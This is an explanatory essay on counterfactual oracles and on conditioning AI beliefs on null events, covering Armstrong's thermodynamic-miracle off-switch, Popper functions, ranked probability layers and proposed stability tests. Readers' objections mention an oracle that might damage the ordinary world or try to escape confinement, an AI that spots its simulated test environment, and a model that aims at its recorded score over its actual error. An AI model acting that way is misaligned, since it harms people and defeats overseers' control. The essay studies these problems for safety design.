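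In Armstrong's main example, the signal is a 100-bit code meaning ON that people send to a second AI. The second AI starts if it receives exactly this code and erases itself otherwise. If the gas overwrites the code with 100 random bits, they have only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of matching it. The first AI therefore plans as if the second AI will almost certainly stay off. It would accept a bet that wins one unit of utility if the code fails to arrive and loses a million if it arrives, because the expected loss given X is below 10⁻²⁴.

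In reality the code almost certainly arrives, and the first AI observes this, as it expected to. Its actions now affect its utility only if the gas replaced ON with an identical ON, so it acts as if that had happened and treats the second AI as switched on. Armstrong calls this a false thermodynamic miracle, because the AI acts as if the gas had rewritten the signal while people know that the signal simply went through. The AI could foresee that it would probably have to reverse its plans, but it has almost no reason to prepare, because a reversal has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ given X.

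Armstrong also describes a version without gas. A computer asks the AI how probable each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible signals is, then sends the one with the lowest estimate, choosing the first in order if there is a tie. The computer therefore never sends a signal that the AI considers more likely than another. Armstrong argues that this forces the AI to give every signal the same probability, in which case the computer sends all zeros and people can know this in advance. He considers the gas more secure, because a capable AI might escape the computational restrictions or make its estimates slightly unequal.

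### Why this is still conditioning

Armstrong's AI never updates on X, but it weights the background hypotheses just as the ratio formula does, because u(a) is an expected utility given X. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove the equivalence in general for effective disbelief, their method of giving an agent a fixed reward whenever a certain event happens. The agent then behaves exactly as if it had conditioned on the event not happening.

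They illustrate this with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone who has one. It earns a point for each such drink, but loses one instead if a human check, made 1% of the time, finds that the wristband went to someone under age. It also loses a point whenever it asks for identification. Half the visitors are under age, and judging age by looks is right two times in three. Giving everyone a wristband earns an average of 0.99 per visitor, while going by looks earns about 0.50. If the reward is constant except when a human checks, only checked visitors affect the robot's choice, so it behaves as if a human will always check. Among those visitors, going by looks earns an average of 1/6, and giving everyone a wristband earns nothing.

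A thermodynamic miracle might need a bizarre explanation, unlike a check made 1% of the time. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the gas is far hotter than people think, and that this would make overwriting a billion times more probable. Given X, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the gas is hot. If the likely cause is a fire at the factory, the AI will plan for a fire there. Constant utility in the other worlds does not prevent this, because it does not change the likelihood ratio.

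A narrow definition of X can exclude some rival explanations, though. Suppose the gas molecules have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of overwriting the signal on their own, and a hidden superintelligence has a prior probability of one in a million and would certainly tamper with the signal. If X means only "something other than ON arrives", tampering counts, and the odds are 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of the superintelligence. If X means that the gas molecules overwrote the signal on their own, tampering doesn't count. X is then no more likely with a superintelligence than without one, so the probability of a superintelligence stays at one in a million. The same approach works for the 100-bit device if X is "the device worked, and all its bits came up 0 by chance". A fault contradicts X, so the answer is 0.7.

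The narrow definition doesn't help against an adversary who heats the gas and then leaves the molecules to move on their own. A simulator who arranges every molecule is a harder case, since the definition would have to state whether such an overwriting happened by itself. Armstrong regards the difficulty of defining a thermodynamic miracle, and of ensuring that the AI can't affect it, as a practical flaw rather than a theoretical one. But an oracle's answer depends mostly on the definition, so it is hard to treat the difficulty as merely practical.

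No instrument can distinguish an ON signal that passed straight through from one that the gas replaced with another ON, so nobody could give the AI a reward that depends on the difference. The AI therefore needs a utility function defined over its own model of the world, in which the two cases differ. It also needs exact arithmetic. If P(X) is 10⁻²⁰ and two actions differ by 2 units of utility given X, their expected utilities differ by 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which a small rounding error or a slight preference between the actions in worlds without X would outweigh.

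### Objections from readers

One reader of Armstrong's proposal asked why the AI would change course after ON arrives rather than stop, since it can be nearly sure that no miracle occurred. Another replied that stopping gains nothing. Every action has the same utility if no miracle occurred, so the tiny chance that a miracle replaced one ON signal with another still determines what the AI does. The reply is correct if that chance is above zero and the AI uses its exact value. An AI that rounded it down to zero would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

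A more worrying objection is that the AI would sacrifice anything in the ordinary world for a small gain in the world where X happens. If confined, it might try to escape. A defender answered that the proposal isn't a method of confinement, and that an AI with an ordinary goal would be just as likely to escape. This reply doesn't address the damage the AI might do in the ordinary world. An AI with an ordinary goal has some reason to avoid damaging the world people live in, but Armstrong's AI has none unless the same action would also do damage given X. The risk is smaller for an oracle, which can act only by answering, but people still read its answers in the worlds where its utility is constant. If two answers score equally well given X, the oracle has no reason to choose the one that is safer to read.

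The same critic doubted that people could test such an AI in a simulation, because any imperfection might show the AI that its surroundings were not real. The defender regarded this as a separate problem. It is separate from the algebra, but it affects any attempt to check how the AI would behave after a real miracle.

Another reader wondered what would happen if the miracle happened elsewhere, such as in the bits that follow the ON code. The code would then get through in a world that counted towards the AI's utility, so the AI would no longer act as if the code had failed. Armstrong's formulation avoids this by tying X to a specific point in the wire. If X were "a miracle somewhere in the gas", the most probable way for it to happen would usually leave the signal unchanged.

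## Whether the three formal accounts give different answers

A designer who wants her oracle to condition on an event of probability zero, rather than intervene on it, can write its beliefs as a Popper function, as ranked layers or as a limit of ordinary probabilities. For the same beliefs about the device, all three forms give the same answers as long as the oracle distinguishes only finitely many states and can suppose any combination of them. In that case, she can't keep out bizarre explanations just by choosing a different form.

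In the example of the dial with the worn bearing, she might consider a faulty device infinitely less likely than a working one when an erasure happens. The table shows this ranking in each form. The layer p₀ covers the cases without an erasure, p₁ those where the device works and E happens, and p₂ those where the device is faulty and E happens. As before, the factory meets its target with probability 0.7 if the device works and 0.1 if it is faulty.

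| Form | How it expresses the ranking | Probability of a fault given E | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked layers | p₀, then p₁, then p₂ | 0 | 0.7 |
| Popper function | P(E) = 0 and P(working device given E) = 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Infinitesimals | (1 − ε − ε²)p₀ + εp₁ + ε²p₂ | ε / (1 + ε), which rounds to 0 | 0.7, after rounding |
| Limit | The same sum with ε = 1/n, as n grows | 1 / (n + 1), which tends to 0 | 0.7 |

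If she reverses the ranking, all four rows give 0.1. If she puts both explanations in one layer, weighted by their prior probabilities, all four give 0.7 − 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Her ranking, not her choice of formalism, determines whether the bizarre hypothesis dominates.

### Translating between the forms

To turn layers into a Popper function, Halpern finds the first layer that gives the condition a positive probability and applies the ratio formula there. The reverse translation is more useful to an auditor, because it recovers the layers from an oracle's answers. The auditor first finds the smallest set of states to which the oracle gives probability 1 without any condition. In the example, this top layer contains the cases without an erasure. The auditor then asks the oracle to suppose that none of those states is actual. The oracle now gives probability 1 to the states where the device works and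 E happened, which form the second layer. Ruling out those states too leaves the fault. Each round removes at least one state, so the process ends.

On a finite space, each Popper function corresponds in this way to exactly one list of non-overlapping layers. Blume and colleagues stated this without proof. Hammond proved it for the case where every possible event can serve as a condition, and Halpern extended the proof to functions that treat some events as impossible.

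We can turn layers into infinitesimal probabilities by weighting them by powers of ε, as in the table. Halpern calls two systems equivalent if they rank every pair of bets in the same order by expected value. The choice of infinitesimal doesn't matter by this standard. On a finite space, every system of layers has an equivalent infinitesimal system and vice versa, even if the layers overlap.

Hammond, who wanted probabilities suitable for games, gives four equivalent ways to describe beliefs about a finite set of states:

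- conditional probabilities for every possible condition, which amount to a Popper function;
- ranked layers that don't overlap;
- a logarithm for each pair of states, showing how many times more probable one is than the other, with plus or minus infinity allowed;
- infinitesimal probabilities in which each state has a single power of ε.

In the table's ranking, the logarithm of the odds of a working device against a fault, given E, is plus infinity. If both are in one layer at their prior odds, it is the natural logarithm of a billion, about 20.7. Definitions by limits belong to the same family. Roger Myerson, who brought these conditional probabilities into game theory, defined them as limits of ordinary ones in which every state has a positive probability, whereas Hammond defines them directly, by rules such as the multiplication rule.

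### An oracle that accepts only some conditions

The translation from a Popper function to layers assumes that an oracle able to suppose a condition can also suppose any weaker one. Halpern shows what can go wrong otherwise, with an example that we can adapt to erasures. Suppose an oracle accepts only four queries, each of which names two possible explanations for an erasure. It answers as follows:

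- Given chance or a jam, the two are equally likely.
- Given chance or tampering, tampering is twice as likely.
- Given tampering or a staged world, the two are equally likely.
- Given a jam or a staged world, the jam is twice as likely.

No rule of conditional probability connects these answers, because none of the four conditions contains another, but they still can't all come from one set of beliefs. The first answer makes a jam as likely as chance. The second and third make a staged world twice as likely as chance, and the fourth then makes a jam four times as likely as chance. No list of layers or infinitesimal system can produce all four answers. An auditor could expose the conflict by asking the oracle to suppose that one of the four explanations is true, because any reply would break the multiplication rule. Hammond rules out such beliefs from the start by requiring his logarithms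 to cancel around any loop of states.

A designer who trains an oracle on a fixed list of queries could produce this kind of inconsistency without noticing. The oracle would have no overall ranking of bizarre explanations, and its answer would depend on which alternatives the user happened to mention. Halpern proves that some system of layers always fits if the conditions form a tree, in which any two are either mutually exclusive or nested. A player's information in a game has this structure if she never forgets what she has learned. Several systems may fit, so the answers need not determine a unique ranking.

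### Infinitely many possibilities

On infinite spaces, the results depend on countable additivity. Under this rule, if an event divides into exclusive cases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the probabilities of the cases must add up to the probability of the event, even if the list never ends. For example, a fair coin can land heads for the first time on toss 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, which add up to 1, the probability that it ever lands heads. Kolmogorov's standard theory includes this rule, whereas Popper's requires additivity only for finite lists.

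With countable additivity, Popper functions still match a subclass of lexicographic systems one to one, a result that Halpern credits to Wolfgang Spohn. Systems in this subclass may have infinitely many layers, and each layer assigns probability one to some set of states that every earlier layer assigns probability zero. An infinite set of hypotheses therefore does not by itself break this match. For example, an oracle that weights every computer program by its length can satisfy countable additivity because the weights have a finite total.

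The match fails without countable additivity. Halpern's counterexample, due to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The events are the finite sets of tickets and the sets that leave out only finitely many. Given a finite set, each ticket in it is equally likely to win, so given tickets 3, 5 and 8, each has probability 1/3. Given a set that leaves out only finitely many tickets, every finite set has probability 0. This is a Popper function, but it isn't countably additive, because each ticket has probability 0 before any conditioning and yet one of them must win.

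No list of layers can produce the same answers. If one did, it would have a first layer that gives some single ticket, m, a positive probability. Let n be any other ticket. No earlier layer gives "m or n" a positive probability, so this layer determines the odds between them. Those odds must be even, so n has the same probability as m. Since n could be any other ticket, all tickets have the same positive probability in this layer. But however small that probability is, enough tickets together would have a total probability above 1, which is impossible.

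Infinitesimals avoid the contradiction. If each ticket has probability ε, then k tickets have kε, and all tickets except k have 1 − kε. Given that the winner is one of k tickets, the ratio formula then assigns each of them a probability of 1/k, as the Popper function does. Ranked layers could also represent the lottery if their weights didn't have to add up to 1. A second layer in which every ticket has a weight of 1 would then be enough. Halpern notes that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi allowed such weights in the 1950s.

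Bizarre hypotheses could form such a lottery. A designer might imagine a staged world for every whole number and have no reason to consider one more likely than another. She could treat them all equally by using infinitesimals, but not by putting them all in one ordinary layer. But if she ranks the whole family below the working device, both methods give 0.7 as the answer about the factory. The choice of method affects only questions about which staged world is actual.

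Infinitesimal systems remain more general than layers even with countable additivity, if we add infinite sums separately for each power of ε. Halpern's example gives an endless list of states the probabilities

1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2, 1/32 + ε/4, …

The ordinary parts can serve as the top layer, but half of the corrections are negative, so they can't serve as the second. If the list of states were finite, we could make every correction positive by adding a large enough multiple of the ordinary parts and subtracting the same amount from the top layer. Here the multiple must be at least 4 for the second state, 8 for the fourth, 16 for the sixth, and so on, so no single multiple works for all of them. Halpern proves that no other list of layers works either.

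Brickhill and Horsten connect Popper functions and infinitesimals without assuming countable additivity. Their infinitesimal functions give every possible event a positive probability, defined by the event's weighted share of larger and larger finite samples of outcomes. Applying the ratio formula to any such function and rounding the result to the nearest real number gives a Popper function infinitely close to it. They also prove the converse, that every Popper function is infinitely close to one of their infinitesimal functions.

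The converse is harder, because in Brickhill and Horsten's theory the probabilities of any two single outcomes have an ordinary ratio. A fault that is infinitely less likely than a working device therefore can't be a single outcome. For a finite set of explanations, Brickhill and Horsten give each one infinitely many outcomes and restrict which samples are allowed. The number of outcomes a sample contains for an explanation must exceed the square of the number for any lower-ranked one. A sample with 1,000 outcomes for the fault, for example, must have more than a million for the working device. The fault's share shrinks towards zero as the samples grow because the ranking is built into the rule for choosing them.

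### What one form contains and another leaves out

Brickhill and Horsten conclude that Popper functions, their infinitesimal functions and lexicographic probabilities are "in a good sense interchangeable". Halpern is more cautious. Vann McGee had earlier proved a theorem that also matched Popper functions with infinitesimal ones, and Halpern objects that rounding away infinitesimals can remove differences that affect decisions.

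His example needs only two states, say the two sides of a coin. The top layer gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and the second gives heads probability 1. These layers overlap, since both give heads a positive probability. In infinitesimal form, heads has probability 1/2 + ε/2. Someone with these beliefs bets on heads if both sides pay the same, but switches to tails if tails pays even slightly more. The corresponding Popper function gives each side exactly 1/2, and no Popper function can produce this pattern of bets.

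The omission does not affect forecasts, because the probability of heads is 1/2 in every form. It matters only when an oracle has to choose between equally accurate answers, and a designer may not want a lower layer to break that tie. Dominiak and colleagues point out that choosing by conditional probability systems is compatible with standard expected-utility theory, but choosing by ranked layers is not.

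Popper functions also omit some comparisons between very large sets. In the fair lottery, a bet on every ticket seems slightly better than a bet on every ticket except number 7. The infinitesimal account gives these bets probabilities 1 and 1 − ε, but the Popper function gives both probability 1. Pruss, in *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities*, argues that conditional probabilities alone cannot generate comparisons of this sort. He wants a theory to capture them. For example, it should count a dart hitting the exact centre of a target as more likely than a contradiction, though both have probability zero in the classical theory.

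According to Halpern, Asheim and Perea showed that, even on a finite space, conditional probabilities can represent some conditional preferences that layers and infinitesimals can't. Infinitesimals also require a larger number system, while layers need only ordinary probabilities.

The extra precision can also make choices change abruptly. In another of Halpern's examples, one state has probability 1/3 − ε, and infinitely many others have probabilities 1/6, 1/12, 1/24 and so on, which add up to 1/3. A bet on the first state is better than a bet on any finite number of the others, whose probabilities add up to less than 1/3 − ε, but worse than a bet on all of them. An oracle that checked longer and longer finite lists of the others would make the same choice every time, then have to reverse it for the complete list.

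### Exact points on a dial

The dial has infinitely many points, but a query about two marks needs only a few states. The choice of formalism starts to matter when a designer wants the oracle to treat every point alike.

Suppose infinitely many marks on the rim are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the oracle conditions on the pointer having stopped at one of them. If any two marks are equally likely given that the pointer stopped at one of the two, the multiplication rule makes all the marks equally likely. Countable additivity rules this out, because the probabilities must add up to one, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive. The designer therefore has to give up countable additivity or accept that some pairs of exact points don't have even odds. Halpern shows that ranked layers can cover every point on a line if a uniform top layer is followed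 by a separate layer for each point. But then no two points have even odds, because the point whose layer comes earlier is infinitely more likely.

Pruss (2022) notes that infinitesimal probabilities on a circle can't both give every point a positive probability and stay the same under rotation. If we repeatedly turn the dial by one radian, a mark on it never returns to where it started. Let A be the infinite set of points that the mark visits, including its starting point. One more turn moves each point of A to the next, which leaves A without the starting point. If turning the dial doesn't change probabilities, A with and without that point must be equally likely. But if every point has a positive infinitesimal probability, the smaller set must be less likely. Pruss describes another range of values that can satisfy both requirements. Every Popper function that allows all possible conditions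 can be derived from probabilities with those values. A Popper function can make the two sets equally likely given A, because it can give the starting point probability zero given A.

Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, examines more generally when each kind of theory can preserve such symmetries. The loss on the circle has only a slight effect on the oracle's numerical answers. Another of Halpern's theorems shows that every Popper function matches an infinitesimal system once we round the conditional probabilities. An oracle that used infinitesimals could therefore give the same rounded answers as a Popper function that treats all points alike, and differ only in how it chose between tied options.

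Limits have another ambiguity on infinite spaces, since different sets that shrink to the same null event can give different answers, as they did for the meridian. Trésor and Lukashchuk say the ambiguity arises because ordinary probability theory can't distinguish a null event from an impossible one. Popper functions and infinitesimals can distinguish the two, but as Meehan and Zhang argue, they don't remove the ambiguity.

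## What could fix the ranking of background hypotheses

A Popper function, a list of layers and a limit can each rank a working device above or below a faulty one when an erasure happens, so the reason for choosing one order has to come from outside the formalism. A designer might hope the oracle will learn the right order from its rewards. If it doesn't, she can write the order into the specification or require that an erasure carry no information about the background.

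### How much a rare erasure can teach

The counterfactual oracle's expected reward is P(E), the probability of an erasure, multiplied by the expected score given one. Suppose the factory has a 0.7 chance of meeting its target, given an erasure. Under the squared-error rule, an answer of 0.1 scores 0.6² = 0.36 worse on average than an answer of 0.7 if an erasure occurs. Before the draw, the expected advantage of answering 0.7 is only 0.36 × P(E).

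| Erasure rate | Advantage of answering 0.7 | Questions needed for about 1,000 erasures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.18 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00036 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.00000036 | 1 billion |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| Null event | 0 | No number is enough |

An ideal reward-maximiser would respond to any advantage above zero. For a real system, the designer could multiply the reward by 1/P(E), which restores the advantage to 0.36 whenever P(E) is above zero but is undefined when P(E) is zero. The rewards would then be huge and rare, and their variance would grow roughly in proportion to 1/P(E), so the oracle would need as many questions as before to learn the same thing.

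Moderately rare feedback can be enough. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) simulates a forecaster that draws on 225 experts over 50,000 rounds and sees the outcomes of only some rounds. The forecaster did only slightly worse than one that saw every outcome, and the number of outcomes it needed grew more slowly than the number of rounds. However, *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves that a forecaster limited to a fixed number of outcomes must fall short by at least a certain amount.

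Paul Christiano argues in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that choosing training cases unpredictably also keeps them similar to other cases, but this doesn't ensure that the oracle's answers assume the ordinary background. For example, an oracle that attributed every erasure to a fault would still give the same answer whether or not people later read it.

A good incentive also doesn't determine the trained oracle's goal. A comment on Wei Dai's post compares a model whose goal is to minimise its actual error with one whose goal is to minimise the error recorded by the grading machine. They behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so we can't tell them apart by their scores in those episodes.

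### Null events leave no useful record

Ranked layers can restore the incentive in principle. When a null erasure makes every answer tie in the top layer, the first layer that gives E a positive probability breaks the tie.

This incentive excludes weakly dominated answers, as Blume and colleagues intended. For the factory, it excludes an answer of 1.2, because an answer of 1 scores better whether or not the factory meets its target. It doesn't exclude 0.1, which scores better than 0.7 if the factory misses its target. The choice between 0.1 and 0.7 depends on which background the layer contains. If a fault ranks first, the oracle has an incentive to answer 0.1, so the incentive already depends on the ranking that the designer hoped the oracle would learn from it.

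Researchers have tried to train systems with ranked objectives. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the policies that come within a chosen tolerance of the best result on the first objective, then selects among these by the second objective, and repeats this for any later ones. The tolerance can let the second objective change an oracle's answer on an ordinary background. If the oracle may lose up to 0.01 in expected score where the best answer is 0.7, every answer from 0.6 to 0.8 passes the first stage, and a second objective that favours 0.1 would then select 0.6.

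*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees, because the usual equation for breaking a long task into steps doesn't apply to ranked objectives. An oracle that gives one answer and shuts down avoids much of this difficulty, but it still needs a reward for each objective, and a null erasure never supplies one. The designer could create erasures in a simulated world, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* does, but she would then be deciding how often faults cause them.

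She can't use observed frequencies to correct a bad choice. Even if she spins the dial once a second for a billion years, the probability that the pointer ever stops at a mark chosen in advance is zero, because each spin adds zero. If it did stop there once and she found a worn bearing, that observation would fit any probability above zero for a worn bearing given E. She can record how often the bearing is worn when the pointer stops near the mark, but this helps only if she assumes that the mark resembles its surroundings.

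Experience with ordinary questions might correct some bizarre beliefs. Christiano (2015), in *We can imagine two regimes*, considers an AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation. He would call this a learning failure, since the AI should conclude after its hundredth mistaken prediction that it isn't in one. Yudkowsky replies that the belief might be correct, because simulating such an AI takes few resources and a distant superintelligence could actually run the simulations. If it is, a process that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

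Christiano's remedy also requires mistakes that people can observe. The hypothesis that simulators would step in only after a null erasure makes the same predictions as the ordinary background about everything else, so nothing the oracle sees in normal use counts against it.

### Writing the ranking down

A designer who can't learn the ranking can stipulate it. This is reasonable because her users are asking about the ordinary world, so they are already assuming that the device works. She needs no evidence for that assumption, just as a physics teacher needs no evidence that the pulley in a problem is frictionless.

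But "ignore bizarre explanations" is too vague for a specification. For the dial, she would have to list pointer jams at a mark, sensors that report a hit wherever the pointer stops, bugs in the program that deletes the answer, people who tamper with any of these, and simulators who stage the whole event. She would also have to decide which of these belong in the same layer and how to weight them, in case a user asks a follow-up question that assumes a fault.

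The specification also needs a rule for hypotheses that nobody listed, since a forgotten fault in the top layer can dominate the answer, while a forgotten ordinary possibility in a lower layer is left out of it. If there is a 5% chance of a strike, which would make the factory miss its target, the factory's overall 0.7 chance of meeting the target already accounts for that. If the designer forgets to list strikes, the chance rises to 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. The oracle would understate risk in the same way if the designer forgot floods or wars.

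A safer default keeps every unlisted hypothesis at the probability it had before the supposition. The strike then stays at 5%, and an overlooked fault with a prior of 10⁻¹⁵ stays at 10⁻¹⁵. This applies the unchanged-background test to the unlisted hypotheses, and a designer who accepts that has little reason to treat the listed ones differently.

It may also be hard to check that an oracle has adopted a stipulated ranking. Blume and colleagues describe a coin that lands heads or tails with equal probability in the top layer. In the next layer, it either lands on its edge or comes up heads because somebody tossed it dishonestly. If nobody can tell honest heads from dishonest heads, nobody can settle a bet between them, so a person's choices can't reveal how she ranks the two. An auditor can detect how an oracle ranks faults by asking about the factory, because faults reduce its chances, but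 she couldn't detect how the oracle ranks two kinds of tampering with identical consequences.

Allowing infinitesimal probabilities doesn't supply the ranking either. Pruss has argued that there is no rational reason to give a single event one infinitesimal probability rather than another. *Internality, transfer, and infinitesimal modeling of infinite processes* replies that this doesn't hold for internal hyperfinite measures, which treat an infinite set of outcomes much like a finite one. Such a measure might settle the probability of each point on an evenly balanced dial, but it would leave open the rank of a jam, which isn't one of those equally likely points.

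### What independence means for a null event

The designer may prefer a general principle to a list, such as requiring the erasure E to be independent of each background hypothesis H. If E has probability zero, the usual definition of independence, P(E and H) = P(E)P(H), always holds because both sides are zero. For the same reason, P(E given H) = P(E) holds for any H with a positive prior. An engineer who proves that a worn bearing makes an erasure no more probable has therefore proved nothing about how probable a worn bearing is given an erasure. Of the three forms of independence, only P(H given E) = P(H) still constrains the answer, because it requires the probability of H to stay the same after conditioning on E.

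Fitelson and Hájek conclude that one event can be independent of a second even though the second depends on the first. In their example, somebody picks a point at random between 0 and 1. Learning that the point lies between 1/4 and 3/4 leaves the probability that it is exactly 1/2 at zero, but learning that it is exactly 1/2 raises the probability that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4 from one half to one. The designer must therefore require the background to be independent of the erasure, because requiring the erasure to be independent of the background is too weak.

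Infinitesimals make these three conditions equivalent again, but Halpern shows that exact independence then depends on details that don't affect any choice. Suppose an erasure and a fault each have infinitesimal probability ε. They are independent if both happen with probability ε², but not if both happen with probability ε³. Yet both probability assignments rank every pair of bets with ordinary payoffs the same way.

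One could ignore infinitesimal differences, but the result depends on which differences one ignores. Blume and colleagues compare three definitions, from strongest to weakest:

1. The joint probabilities are exact products of the separate ones.
2. A person's preferences among bets on one quantity are the same whatever value the other quantity takes.
3. The joint probabilities differ from such products by at most an infinitesimal.

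These definitions are equivalent for ordinary probabilities, but they can disagree about an erasure with infinitesimal probability. Suppose a fault has a prior of 10⁻⁹, and the erasure has probability ε² if the device works and ε if it is faulty. P(fault and E) and P(fault) × P(E) are both infinitesimal, so their difference is too, and the weakest definition counts the fault and the erasure as independent. But if we round the prior of a working device up to 1,

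P(fault given E) = 10⁻⁹ε / (10⁻⁹ε + ε²) = 10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + ε),

which rounds to 1. The oracle would be practically certain of a fault and answer 0.1. The preference-based definition rejects this case, because someone with these beliefs would bet on a working device without an erasure and on a faulty one with it.

Halpern proposes comparing P(H given E) with P(H) and ignoring an infinitesimal gap between them. The example also fails this test, and systems that rank all bets in the same order always agree on whether a case passes. But checking each state of the device separately isn't enough, as we can see by adapting another of his examples to a device with two possible faults.

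| State of the device | No erasure | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 − 3ε − 3ε² | ε |
| Worn bearing | ε | ε² |
| Bad sensor | ε | 2ε² |

Each fault has an infinitesimal probability with or without an erasure, so the answer about the factory rounds to 0.7 in both cases. But the erasure can matter if a user asks what would happen if the device were faulty. The two faults are equally likely without an erasure, but a bad sensor is twice as likely as a worn bearing with one. If the factory's chance is 0.1 with a worn bearing and 0.7 with a bad sensor, the erasure changes the answer from 0.4 to 0.5. Halpern's full definition therefore requires independence to hold under further conditions, such as the device being faulty.

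A designer could require exact products, or at least beliefs that rank all bets as some exact product would. Game theorists need this strong version to describe players who make mistakes independently of one another. *Lexicographic probabilities and equilibrium refinements* calls it a stringent requirement that is "perhaps not totally compelling" as a principle of choice. For an oracle, the preference-based version seems strong enough, because it makes the oracle treat questions about the background the same way with and without the erasure.

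Even so, conditional probabilities can miss a connection. In *Independence and probability*, Pruss (2020) imagines three darts thrown independently at a line from 0 to 1. Event A happens if the first dart lands in the left half, and event B happens if the second one does. Both events also happen if the third dart hits exactly 1/2, so the third dart can cause both. But every conditional probability involving only A, B and their combinations is the same as it would be without the third dart. Pruss concludes that genuine independence is a matter of causation or rationality, which probabilities alone don't capture. An auditor who asked only about the erasure and the factory could similarly miss a common cause that has probability zero.

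### The same answer as an intervention

Requiring independence gives the same answer as intervening on the erasure, because both weight each background H by P(H) instead of P(H given E).

But independence passes the unchanged-background test by assuming that faults don't make the erasure more likely. That assumption is false in the example, where the problem arises because the faulty device shows 100 zeros one time in ten.

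The harm from assuming independence depends on where the user applies the assumption. If she built it into the oracle's beliefs about the actual world, the oracle would miss real faults. Intervention avoids this by confining the assumption to the supposed world. But there is no independent evidence for the ranking that intervention uses either. It uses the prior probabilities because the user wants the background unchanged, which is also the best argument for stipulating independence.

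She doesn't always have to stipulate it. With a random draw at a moderate erasure rate, engineers can check the assumption against real erasures.

### Testing whether the answers stay stable

One test that bears on the dispute is to ask an oracle the same questions while lowering the erasure rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 and beyond. Its answers should remain stable if they stay tied to the ordinary background. The experimenters would need to train the oracle on the same number of erasures at each rate, so that lack of practice at the lower rates didn't look like a change in reasoning. They would also have to keep people's reactions to an erasure the same, since losing an answer is routine at 1 in 2 and surprising at 1 in 1,000.

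Nobody seems to have published such a test. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not report comparing erasure rates in their experiment, and doing so would have told them little because their network never had to infer why an erasure had happened. A useful test needs an oracle with enough information about devices and manipulators to draw conclusions from a rare erasure.

The next table shows the results such a test would give in the factory example, assuming that the factory's chance is 0.1 in every bizarre background. It compares an oracle that conditions on the erasure, for two possible probability floors, with one that intervenes.

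| Ordinary chance of an erasure | Conditioning, floor of 10⁻¹⁰ | Conditioning, floor of 10⁻⁶ | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7000 | 0.7000 | 0.7000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7000 | 0.6994 | 0.7000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.6999 | 0.4000 | 0.7000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.6455 | 0.1006 | 0.7000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.1059 | 0.1000 | 0.7000 |

Between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1,000, the answers differ by less than 0.001, which is probably too little to detect in a real system. Stable answers in this range therefore wouldn't show whether the oracle was conditioning or intervening. An unstable answer would suggest that the floor was much higher than the designer thought, or that the erasure was connected to something ordinary, like the storms that distorted the harvest forecast.

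Experimenters could tell whether an oracle conditions or intervenes by deliberately raising the floor. Suppose they simulate a device that is faulty in one run in 1,000 and, when faulty, shows all zeros one time in ten, which puts the floor at 1 in 10,000. An oracle that conditions should answer about 0.64 with 10 bits and 0.14 with 17, while one that intervenes should answer about 0.70 in both cases. Even with 17 bits, 1,000 erasures would take only about nine million simulated runs.

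This would show how an oracle treats a known fault at rates where people can still check its answers. The oracle might treat a superintelligence that nobody had mentioned quite differently, and stable answers above the floor don't prove that answers would stay stable below it.
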